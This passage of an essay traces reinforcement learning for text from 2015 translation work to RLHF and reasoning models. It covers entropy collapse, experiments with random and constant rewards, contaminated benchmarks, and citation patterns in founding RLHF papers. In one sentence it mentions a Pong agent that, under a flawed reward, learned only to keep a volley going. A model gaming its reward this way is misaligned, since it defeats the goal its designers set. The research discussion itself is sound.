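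Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. Lucky guesses can inflate pass@$k$ in mathematics, so they read the answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hard school math problems that the base model solved, at least one of its answers had sound reasoning.

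Lower entropy was only part of the reason for the trained model's lower pass@$k$. Raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@$k$ slightly, but not to the base model's level, which suggests that training had changed more than the model's confidence. This comparison is one point in the temperature sweep that Caccia and colleagues had recommended for GANs.

Sampling limits what such training can discover. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 0.8% of the time. GRPO learns nothing from the other groups, where every answer is wrong. Distillation avoids this limit because the teacher supplies the solution. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every $k$ shown.

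Other results show that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. The average pass@64 of Jin and colleagues' model rose from 68.4% to 74.4% on five mathematics tests, though it fell from 55.3% to 53.2% on coding and instruction following. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. In Liu, Diao and colleagues' *ProRL*, the long run described earlier, the trained model could solve some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were larger where the starting model was weak, and there were none on some mathematics tests. Longer training alone can't explain why *ProRL*'s results differ from Yue and colleagues', because pass@256 fell steadily in their longest run. *ProRL* also used a wider range of tasks and a KL penalty with periodic resets. *Curriculum Reinforcement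 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can also take a model beyond its base.

Neither side can prove that an ability is absent, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. In practice, though, a solution that used to appear once in thousands of attempts and now appears in most of them is new to anyone who uses the model.

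### Rare tokens and rare solutions

The claims from 2019 and 2025 resemble each other but differ in what narrows and why.

| | Translation, 2019 | Reasoning, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What narrows | Choice of the next token | Choice of the next token, and often the range of problems solved |
| Main cause | Positive rewards reinforce whatever the policy samples | The policy's favourites are usually correct |
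| Effect of a constant reward | Single steps tend to sharpen the distribution | None if the algorithm subtracts the group's average |
| What training cannot promote | Tokens that start below second or third place | Solutions that the base model almost never writes |
| Fall in entropy | 18% in the real translation model | Nearly 90% with GRPO in one study |

A solution can be rare even if each of its tokens is a likely choice. If it depends on ten decisions and the model makes each one correctly half the time, the model writes the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can make that solution common by only raising the probability of tokens that already ranked first or second. A reasoning model can therefore improve greatly within the limits that Choshen and colleagues described.

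Yue, Jin and Petrenko and their colleagues all found the narrowing again, and describe it without citing Choshen and colleagues. Cui and colleagues connect it to a longer line of reinforcement learning work on preserving entropy, including Williams's in the early 1990s, so the idea may have reached RLVR through that work rather than through translation research. The stronger claim, that only nearly correct models improve, did not hold up. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had produced counterexamples with ordinary translation models by 2021, before anyone tested the claim on large reasoning models.

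## Training with a reward that carries no information

Choshen and colleagues suspected that BLEU had little to do with their translation model's improvement, so they trained the German-English model again with the same procedure but gave every translation a reward of 1. Six years later, researchers working on mathematical reasoning ran almost the same experiment with random rewards and got a far larger effect.

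### A constant reward in translation

The constant reward raised the model's test score from 30.31 to 30.72, almost the same as the 30.73 it reached with the BLEU-based reward. The reference tokens also changed rank in much the same way in both runs. Several other reward functions led to scores between 30.73 and 30.84, so the choice of reward made little difference to the score.

A constant reward can still change the model, because individual updates tend to sharpen its distribution even though they cancel out on average. Translation quality also affected the constant-reward run indirectly, because training stopped when BLEU on a development set had not improved for ten evaluations in a row. If the researchers kept the version with the best development score, that choice could have turned random drift into a small gain.

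Choshen and colleagues gave three further reasons for doubting that the reward had caused the improvement. Centring the rewards on zero stopped the model from learning, although it had sped up their simulations. The trained model put more of its probability on its top tokens, which can raise BLEU by itself. In the simulations, training moved the best token up only when it started near the top of the model's ranking.

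The constant-reward run is stronger evidence than any of these. The peakiness and the simulations make another cause plausible but don't show that it affected the real model. Centred rewards also improved translation in later experiments.

### A failed replication

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the constant-reward test in 2021 with their two translation models, one already trained on TED talks and one that had to adapt to them. The scores below come from beam search with five candidates. The last column shows how the average probability of the reference tokens changed in the model that had to adapt.

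| Training | Familiar text: BLEU | Unfamiliar text: BLEU | Probability of reference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | −0.123 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 | +0.095 |
| Policy gradient, baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 | – |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | +0.126 |
| Supervised training on TED talks | – | 29.38 | – |

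On unfamiliar text, real rewards raised BLEU by up to 4.5 points with policy gradient and 6.7 with minimum risk training. The constant reward made the model more confident and less accurate, more than doubling the average probability of the top token while lowering that of the reference tokens. The BLEU score stayed at 20.35 in all three runs, presumably because no later version beat the pretrained model on the development set. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the constant reward raised BLEU by an average of 0.09 points.

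Minimum risk training did best, even though Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not maximise the expected reward. For each sentence, the algorithm draws a set $S$ of candidates and gives each a share $Q(y)$ proportional to $p_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha$. It then increases the average reward under those shares, $\bar r_Q$. The gradient is

$$\alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r_Q\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

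The method therefore has a built-in baseline. Suppose it draws translations B and C from the first worked example, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.9. A typical $\alpha$ of 0.005 makes the two shares almost equal, so the average reward is about 0.7, and the update favours C over B. If both had earned 1, the update would be exactly zero. Minimum risk training also drew five candidates per sentence in this experiment, compared with one for policy gradient, so some of its lead may come from the extra samples.

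The two studies' results are easier to reconcile for real rewards than for constant ones. Choshen and colleagues' model had already been trained on the same kind of data, so a real reward adds little, and an unrelated side effect can easily match that gain.

Why the constant reward added 0.41 points in one study and 0.01 in the other remains unexplained. The models, learning rates and test sets differed. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's run was also a weak test of whether sharpening helps, because on familiar text their constant reward raised the top token's average probability by only 1%, compared with 25% for ordinary policy gradient. However, the test on unfamiliar text contradicted the broader suspicion that reinforcement learning for translation works regardless of the reward.

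### Random rewards for mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, using GRPO with 16 answers per problem. They replaced the usual check on the final answer with less and less informative rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain after 300 steps, in percentage points |
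|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the cleanest test because the other substitute rewards all contain some useful information. Shao and colleagues point out that wrong labels are often close to the right value, and that an answer can match a wrong label only if the checking program can extract the answer.

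Models from two other families, Llama 3 and Olmo 2, gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse. The Olmo models did improve substantially with correct rewards.

A constant reward would have had no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and every advantage would be zero. Shao and colleagues confirmed this by setting the probability of a reward to zero, which left the model unchanged. When a coin toss decides the reward, about half the answers in a group receive a positive advantage and half a negative one, whatever they contain. Random rewards under GRPO are therefore like a constant reward under REINFORCE without a baseline, in that individual updates change the model but average out to zero in plain policy gradient.

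Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points even when each answer had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reward, as it did with reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. At the 1 in 1,000 rate, about 98% of groups contained no rewarded answer and produced no update. In nearly all the others, one answer received an advantage of 3.9 and the other 15 received −0.26.

When rewards are random, most of a good model's answers will be correct whether they are rewarded or penalised. Shao and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that random rewards work because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct.

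### Clipping

Shao and colleagues' own explanation is that PPO's clipping, which GRPO keeps, favours what the model already does. Once a token's probability has moved by more than 20%, clipping blocks updates that would move it further but not those that would bring it back. With random rewards, the remaining updates push the probability back towards its old value.

This push is asymmetric for very likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot reach the upper limit of 1.02, but it can fall below the lower limit of 0.68, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 can cross both limits, at 0.024 and 0.016. Over many updates, the model should do more of what it already tended to do.

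Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Those answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. (The text of the paper gives the second figure as 28%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to about 96%. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model was worse at solving problems with code.

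These results are good evidence that code accounts for part of the gain, but other habits must also contribute. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, rewarding the answer format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. Rewarding answers just for avoiding repetition also improved the model.

The evidence that clipping is the cause is weaker. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways, and on average the gain disappeared. In two of them they changed the batch sizes, which also cut the number of updates to an eighth. In the third they removed clipping from the loss, and results varied so much between runs that some still reached high accuracy.

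Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. The training runs are better evidence against clipping as the explanation than this calculation, which compares the sizes of the two parts but ignores their direction. The ordinary part averages out to zero under random rewards, so a much smaller effect that always favours the same tokens could still matter over hundreds of steps.

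The same runs are also evidence against sharpening as the cause. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found that a translation model could become much peakier without improving.

The version of *Spurious Rewards* published in 2026 nevertheless names clipping bias in its abstract as the explanation. The 2025 abstract had left the mechanism to future work.

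### Leaked test problems

MATH-500 is old enough for its problems and solutions to have appeared in Qwen's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. When tested on problems released in 2025, after the Qwen model came out, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2% correctly.

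Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which the model could not have memorised. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding errors quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had worked mainly because of contamination, since a model that was simply good at mathematics should have improved on the new problems too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

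Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a high-school math competition, fit this account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. But on the 2025 problems, which came out after the models, the gains from substitute rewards mostly vanished, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. Each year's test has only 30 problems, however, so small differences mean little.

The arithmetic experiment also differs from the original in ways unrelated to memorization. Its answers are long decimals, which leave little room for the reasoning habits that help on MATH-500. The correct reward was also more detailed than the random one, since it scored how close an answer was to the right value from 0 to 1, while the random reward was either 0 or 1.

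*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that random rewards can produce gains without contamination. In experiments that used newly generated school-style arithmetic problems and intermediate versions of Olmo 2, some runs with random rewards still produced large gains. These gains appeared only in versions that had begun "mid-training", a late stage of pretraining on selected, more task-focused data. The models may have seen many similar problems then, but they could not have memorised the answers to the new ones.

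### Answer format and prompts

Some of the improvement may just make up for a poor choice of prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been trained for conversation, did much worse on MATH-500 with Qwen's official chat template than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

Shao and colleagues' own tests of prompts provide similar evidence. Accuracy before training ranged from 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt to 68.8% with Latin placeholder text unrelated to mathematics. Changing the prompt therefore added 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards. Better formatting alone can't explain this, because the prompt with the highest share of readable final answers (93%) reached only 61.6% accuracy, while the Latin text had a lower share (84%).

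Others have questioned the evaluation more generally. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores reported in a list of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

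### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. A perfect checker would give the correct answers a total reward above the group average of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

Replacing this checker with a coin toss gives the same expected loss. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The loss is therefore smaller for a model that usually succeeds, and its training is smoother.

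This explains why a strong model might avoid damage, but not why it would improve. The expected loss equals the entire useful signal, so random rewards do not favour correct answers on average. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with only 2 correct answers out of 16 loses 1.75, the same as a model with 14.

The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. Base Llama models had got worse when trained with random rewards, but a Llama model distilled from R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. That run did not use clipping, and it collapsed at around step 150. The distilled model also improved in a run with clipping. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving, while the distilled Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training.

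Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against contamination but acknowledge that both the distilled model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. They also report that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, although it may also be contaminated. Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards improved that model, though more slowly.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the sampled answers explains the difference between models. They took Olmo 2 at the end of its main pretraining and again after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Each version generated a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. Both versions then trained on both sets, so they learned from the same answers with the same rewards.

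| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Accuracy after best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set, so the number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward cannot fully explain the gains. The average gains are a fairer measure than the best of 16 runs, because picking the best run by accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, which is the information that random rewards had removed.

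In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they randomized the whole prompt, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model could therefore improve without seeing any problems during training, as long as the prompt called for mathematical reasoning. The instruction also specified the format of the final answer, so this result is compatible with the format explanation.

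Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities the model has but does not yet use reliably. A model's accuracy before training is a poor guide to these abilities. Two Olmo versions that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

Leaked problems therefore aren't necessary for the effect, though they probably inflated the gains on MATH-500. The default prompt also made the starting score too low. Nobody has measured how much each contributed to the 21.4-point gain, and the role of clipping is still in dispute. Model strength helps predict which models will benefit, but it doesn't explain why updates that average to zero improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* also calls the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

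### An earlier result in a list of six

Shao and colleagues rediscovered the surprising effect in their 2025 paper. They cite Choshen and colleagues once, as the last of six references for the idea that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has. They don't mention the constant-reward experiment, the closest precedent for their own, or cite Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply.

Knowing the translation debate could have saved later researchers some time. By 2021, work on translation had shown that whether the reward's information mattered could depend on how much a model still had to learn from the new data, and that results from one model and dataset might not hold for others.

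### The control experiment

Both episodes are reasons to run the same control, which repeats the training with a reward that does not depend on the quality of the output and keeps everything else unchanged. Choshen and colleagues did this by comparing an informative reward with a constant one, and the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* advises researchers to include uninformative rewards as a routine check.

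The table compares the gains with and without an informative reward. The Kiegeland and Kreutzer results are for policy gradient without a baseline, because a baseline would cancel a constant reward.

| Experiment | Informative reward | Uninformative reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues, translation | 0.42 BLEU | 0.41 (constant) | 0.01 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, familiar text | 0.12 BLEU | 0.01 (constant) | 0.11 |
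| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, unfamiliar text | 2.27 BLEU | 0.00 (constant) | 2.27 |
| Shao and colleagues, MATH-500 | 29.1 points | 21.4 (random) | 7.7 |

The right control depends on the algorithm. A constant reward produces no updates in GRPO, RLOO or minimum risk training, so it would make any real reward look good. Shuffling the real rewards works as a control for all three. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used it on eBay's star ratings in 2018, a year before the constant-reward experiment. For RLVR, one could shuffle the rewards among the answers to each problem, which would keep the number of rewarded answers per problem the same and remove only the information about which answers were right.

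A single control run is not enough, because random rewards can produce anything from a collapse to a large gain. The starting model should also be tested with a good prompt. Otherwise, both the real reward and the control may seem to cause an improvement that a different prompt would have produced without training.

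## Why some findings were carried over and others found again

The table lists each of the eight findings with its first clear statement for text, its best-documented later counterpart, and the number of years between the two.

| Finding | First clear statement | Later counterpart | Years between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model should train on its own output | Ranzato and colleagues, 2015 | On-policy distillation, 2023 | 8 | Carried over |
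| A higher score can mean worse text | Paulus and colleagues, 2017 | Over-optimised reward models, 2020 | 3 | Carried over |
| REINFORCE is too noisy for text | Ranzato and colleagues, 2015 | *Back to Basics*, 2024 | 9 | No longer held |
| A KL penalty keeps a policy's language intact | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | First RLHF on GPT-2, 2019 | 2 | Carried over |
| Quality scores can hide a loss of variety | Caccia and colleagues, 2018 | Kirk and colleagues, 2023 | 5 | Found again |
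| People's ratings may be too unreliable to learn from | Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | First RLHF on GPT-2, 2019 | 1 | Cited in passing |
| Policy gradient narrows a policy's choices | Choshen and colleagues, 2019 | Entropy collapse, 2025 | 6 | Found again |
| A reward without information can seem to work | Choshen and colleagues, 2019 | *Spurious Rewards*, 2025 | 6 | Found again |

Each row of the table shows only the main part of a case. Baselines, for example, were carried over into RLHF even though the warning about noise that had made them seem essential did not hold there. Eleven years after Nakov and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues also found that a flawed score can distort length. The table also can't show how often findings survive in general, because a result that nobody has revived or refuted has no later counterpart.

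A finding's age does not explain whether later researchers carried it over or found it again. The three they carried over were two, three and eight years old at the time. The three they found again were five or six years old, and the one they cited only in passing was a year old.

### What the founding papers cite

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. None of their 45 references is on reinforcement learning for translation, summarisation or captioning, although MIXER had been public for a year and a half. They built on earlier work on learning from preferences in small control problems, and their tasks had little in common with text.

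Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models two years later and discussed the earlier work on text in a full paragraph. Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* introduced InstructGPT in 2022. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF. The next table shows which of nine early papers each of these four papers cites.

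| Early paper | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Bai and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues, MIXER | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google's translation system | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, actor-critic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paulus and colleagues, summaries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, simulated raters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
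| Jaques and colleagues, *Sequence Tutor* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jaques and colleagues, chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay ratings | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, reliability of ratings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

None of the four cites Shen and colleagues' minimum risk training or Rennie and colleagues' greedy baseline.

Five early papers disappear from the table between 2020 and 2022 because the InstructGPT paper has no equivalent of the sentence that cited them in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper. That sentence was about reinforcement learning with automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues also list nine papers that they say used human feedback as a reward, in dialogue, translation, semantic parsing, story generation, review generation and evidence extraction. The InstructGPT paper lists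 the same nine in the same order. The two papers share four authors, so reusing the list was natural.

The reused list also shows that a citation can be weak evidence of influence. It includes Bahdanau and colleagues' actor-critic paper, which used BLEU as the reward rather than human feedback. It also includes the eBay paper, without mentioning that the customers' ratings had worked no better than shuffled ones. A reader of either list would think both papers were successful forerunners of RLHF.

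Stiennon and colleagues defend their use of comparisons by citing a 2019 paper on evaluating chatbots, not the study that had compared scores with pairwise choices.

In their Anthropic paper, Bai and colleagues cite no reinforcement learning on text from before 2019. They probably knew of that work, because two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, also co-wrote Ziegler and colleagues' paper, which has a paragraph on it. Bai and colleagues compare their work mainly with InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA, the two large assistants closest to their own. Readers who want the method's history have to follow the references to the two OpenAI papers of 2019 and 2020.

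A finding can lose its citation because everyone has adopted it. Bai and colleagues study the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model at length, and find that reward grows roughly with its square root, but they cite neither of Jaques's papers. In the history chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues formalised "KL distances" and other standard terms. That fairly describes RLHF's vocabulary, but a reader could easily conclude that the idea began with that paper.

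General histories of RLHF start elsewhere because of how they define the field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The survey concentrates on control problems and on methods that learn the goal only from human feedback. Experiments that used BLEU or ROUGE as the reward fall outside that definition, even though their training had much in common with RLHF.

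### People who worked in both periods

Some findings may have been carried over by the people who made them, and *Back to Basics* is the best example. One of its authors, Julia Kreutzer, had studied learning from translation ratings since 2016, and the paper treats a whole answer as one action, as her earlier work did. Another author, Olivier Pietquin, had a tie to the work on games and robots. He had read a draft of Christiano and colleagues' paper, according to that paper's acknowledgements. *Back to Basics* uses the early text literature more fully than any of the founding RLHF papers.

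Ryan Lowe's case is similar but weaker. The 2016 actor-critic paper lists an "R. Lowe", who appears to be the same person who later co-wrote Stiennon and colleagues' paper and helped to lead the InstructGPT team. Ziegler and colleagues' paper, which Lowe did not co-write, does not cite the actor-critic paper. The two later papers cite it but did not adopt its rewards for individual words or its critic that reads the reference. Lowe's involvement may therefore explain the citations, but it had no visible effect on the method.

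Dzmitry Bahdanau had even more connections. He was first author on the actor-critic paper and co-wrote *Sequence Tutor*. In 2018 he published work on learned rewards with Jan Leike, who had co-written Christiano and colleagues' paper and later helped lead InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues cite the 2018 paper and *Sequence Tutor* but not the actor-critic paper.

The KL penalty is the strongest evidence against this explanation. It is the clearest case of a finding that RLHF carried over, but neither of the two papers that Ziegler and colleagues credit for it shares an author with theirs, so they seem to have learned of the idea by reading.

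A researcher can carry a finding into their own later papers, but others in the field still have to read those papers. Kreutzer co-wrote the 2021 reply to Choshen and colleagues, but the researchers who tested random rewards on reasoning models in 2025 were a different group and did not cite the reply.

### Algorithms from games and robotics

RLHF's training algorithm came from outside text generation. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because their reward model kept changing as people supplied new comparisons, and these methods had already coped with changing rewards. They used one algorithm for Atari and another for robots, with settings that already worked on those tasks. Ziegler and colleagues switched to PPO and kept most of its default settings. This explains why RLHF began with a critic, even though Wu and colleagues had found a year earlier that a learned baseline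 made almost no difference to a good translation model.

The preference for comparisons has the same origin. In the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned from scores, because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, where the researchers limited the size of the rewards, neither was consistently better, so the evidence from games was about as mixed as the evidence from translation.

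RLHF researchers also learned about flawed rewards from games. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Stiennon and colleagues cite both Paulus and colleagues' summaries and a robotics paper as earlier cases of over-optimisation. RLHF researchers would probably have looked for the problem even if nobody had trained a summariser on ROUGE.

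Borrowing from games meant that some lessons about text had to be learned twice. Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy and the critic separate networks, which the 2019 system had not done, because updates to the critic could damage the pretrained policy early in training. Ranzato and colleagues had taken a similar precaution in their 2015 MIXER paper, where they stopped their baseline's errors from changing the main network. Stiennon and colleagues cite that paper, but not where they explain this change.

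Sometimes researchers recognised an earlier lesson after learning it themselves. Ziegler and colleagues collected ratings continuously during training and found that this complicated the software and made it hard to catch poor raters in time. They recommended collecting ratings in batches, and noted that a 2016 study of dialogue had reached similar conclusions. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Sumit Chopra had co-written both that study and the MIXER paper.

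RLHF began in work on games, which explains its algorithm and the form of its feedback, but not which findings about text its researchers ignored. The 2019 paper that took PPO from work on games also took its KL penalty from work on melodies and chatbots.

### New names for old effects

Someone who learned the field as RLHF would have had no obvious reason to search for its older names. Kaufmann and colleagues date the name RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022 and point out that Christiano and colleagues had called their own method preference-based reinforcement learning. The Heidelberg researchers called theirs "bandit structured prediction". Terms for specific problems differ too, so a researcher who searches for "entropy collapse" will not easily find a 2019 paper about "peakiness".

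However, whether a finding in the first table kept its name does not predict whether it was carried over. RLHF researchers carried over what Paulus and colleagues had seen, but called it "over-optimisation". They still called the loss of variety "mode collapse", but had to find it again. Stiennon and colleagues write of "distributional shift" instead of exposure bias, but support the point by citing a paper on exposure bias and the paper that introduced DAgger. The InstructGPT paper does not cite Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence's paper on translation, even though that paper has "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in its title.

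### Warnings and usable methods

Researchers seem to adopt methods more readily than warnings. A KL penalty is one extra term in the reward, and a leave-one-out baseline takes a line of code, but a paper that reports a failure gives readers nothing to add to their own systems. Both of Choshen and colleagues' findings were warnings, and later researchers had to rediscover both.

There are exceptions in both directions. The temperature sweep is a usable method and takes little compute, but studies of RLHF did not adopt it. Paulus and colleagues warned that optimising a single metric such as ROUGE "can be detrimental to the model quality", and Ziegler and colleagues quote this warning in their conclusion.

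How they use that quotation suggests a better explanation. They cite the failure of ROUGE to argue that reinforcement learning for text needs human feedback, so the warning helped justify their project. Choshen and colleagues' paper, published the same year, cast doubt on reinforcement learning for text regardless of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues do not cite it. On this account, researchers carried over the findings they needed to build a system or to explain why it was worth building.

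The treatment of temperature fits this account too. Stiennon and colleagues tried several temperatures and found that always picking the most likely token gave the best summaries, so they used that setting for every model in their final evaluations. This met half of Caccia and colleagues' objection to the GAN papers, because the supervised model was tested at its best setting. The other half of the objection called for measuring variety at each level of quality, which Stiennon and colleagues didn't need to do to show which summaries people preferred.

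This explanation accounts for more of the findings in the table than the others do, but it is also the easiest to fit in hindsight, because almost any finding that researchers used can be described as one they needed. Nobody has tested it on findings chosen in advance, and authors' reasons for leaving a paper out are mostly unknown.

### A short memory

Singh and colleagues (2023) and Wahle and colleagues (2024) found that the age of papers cited in language research has been falling, and Saphra and colleagues (2023) argue that history is repeating itself in the era of large models. If researchers rarely read papers more than a few years old, they will keep rediscovering earlier findings.

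The founding papers of RLHF only partly support this idea. The table counts references more than five years old, by year of publication.

| Paper | References | More than five years old | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 45 | 11 | 24% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 63 | 5 | 8% |

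There is no steady decline, and the paper with the youngest references contains the only full paragraph on earlier text work. An author who read only recent papers would still have found that work in 2019, when the MIXER paper was four years old and most of the others were younger, but by 2022 would have missed the papers from 2015 and 2016.

The age of the early text papers can't explain the rest of the gap. Bai and colleagues cite nine papers from 2017 and 2018, on subjects such as calibration and the detection of unusual inputs, but none of the five early text papers from those years in the citation table. They seem to have chosen papers more by subject than by age. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation for 2025, when Choshen and colleagues' paper was six years old and the field was much larger. Even then, Shao and colleagues did cite it, though not for the experiment that most resembled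 their own.

### Stronger models and the case for testing again

Some early findings fell out of use because they had stopped being true. Anyone who followed all the early warnings in 2019 would have avoided methods that now work well, such as plain REINFORCE and reasoning training without a KL penalty.

Rediscovery can be defended on the grounds that a result from a small translation model is only a guess about a large language model until someone tests it, and the test is new evidence even if the answer is the same. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their smaller models' average accuracy on a set of standard tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt had no worked examples, and about as well as before when it had some. They warn that work on small models alone could lead to "erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger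 models".

The early results were also less settled than a short summary suggests. A researcher in 2025 who had read both Choshen and colleagues' paper and the failed replication could not have predicted how random rewards would affect Qwen, or that they would do little for Llama. The later work on entropy collapse identified a cause that the 2019 simulations had not included.

The defence is a convincing argument for repeating experiments at scale, but it doesn't justify overlooking the originals. Old papers can help researchers choose what to test, even when nobody can trust their results. Repeating Caccia and colleagues' temperature sweep requires only more samples from existing models, and a control with shuffled rewards requires only one more training run. Knowing the earlier results also lets researchers measure what has changed and makes them less likely to mistake an old effect for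 a property of large models.

Scale also doesn't weaken every finding equally. A better model makes REINFORCE less noisy, but it doesn't change what eBay's customers were rating or how ROUGE is calculated, so there was good reason in 2019 to expect the warnings about both to last.
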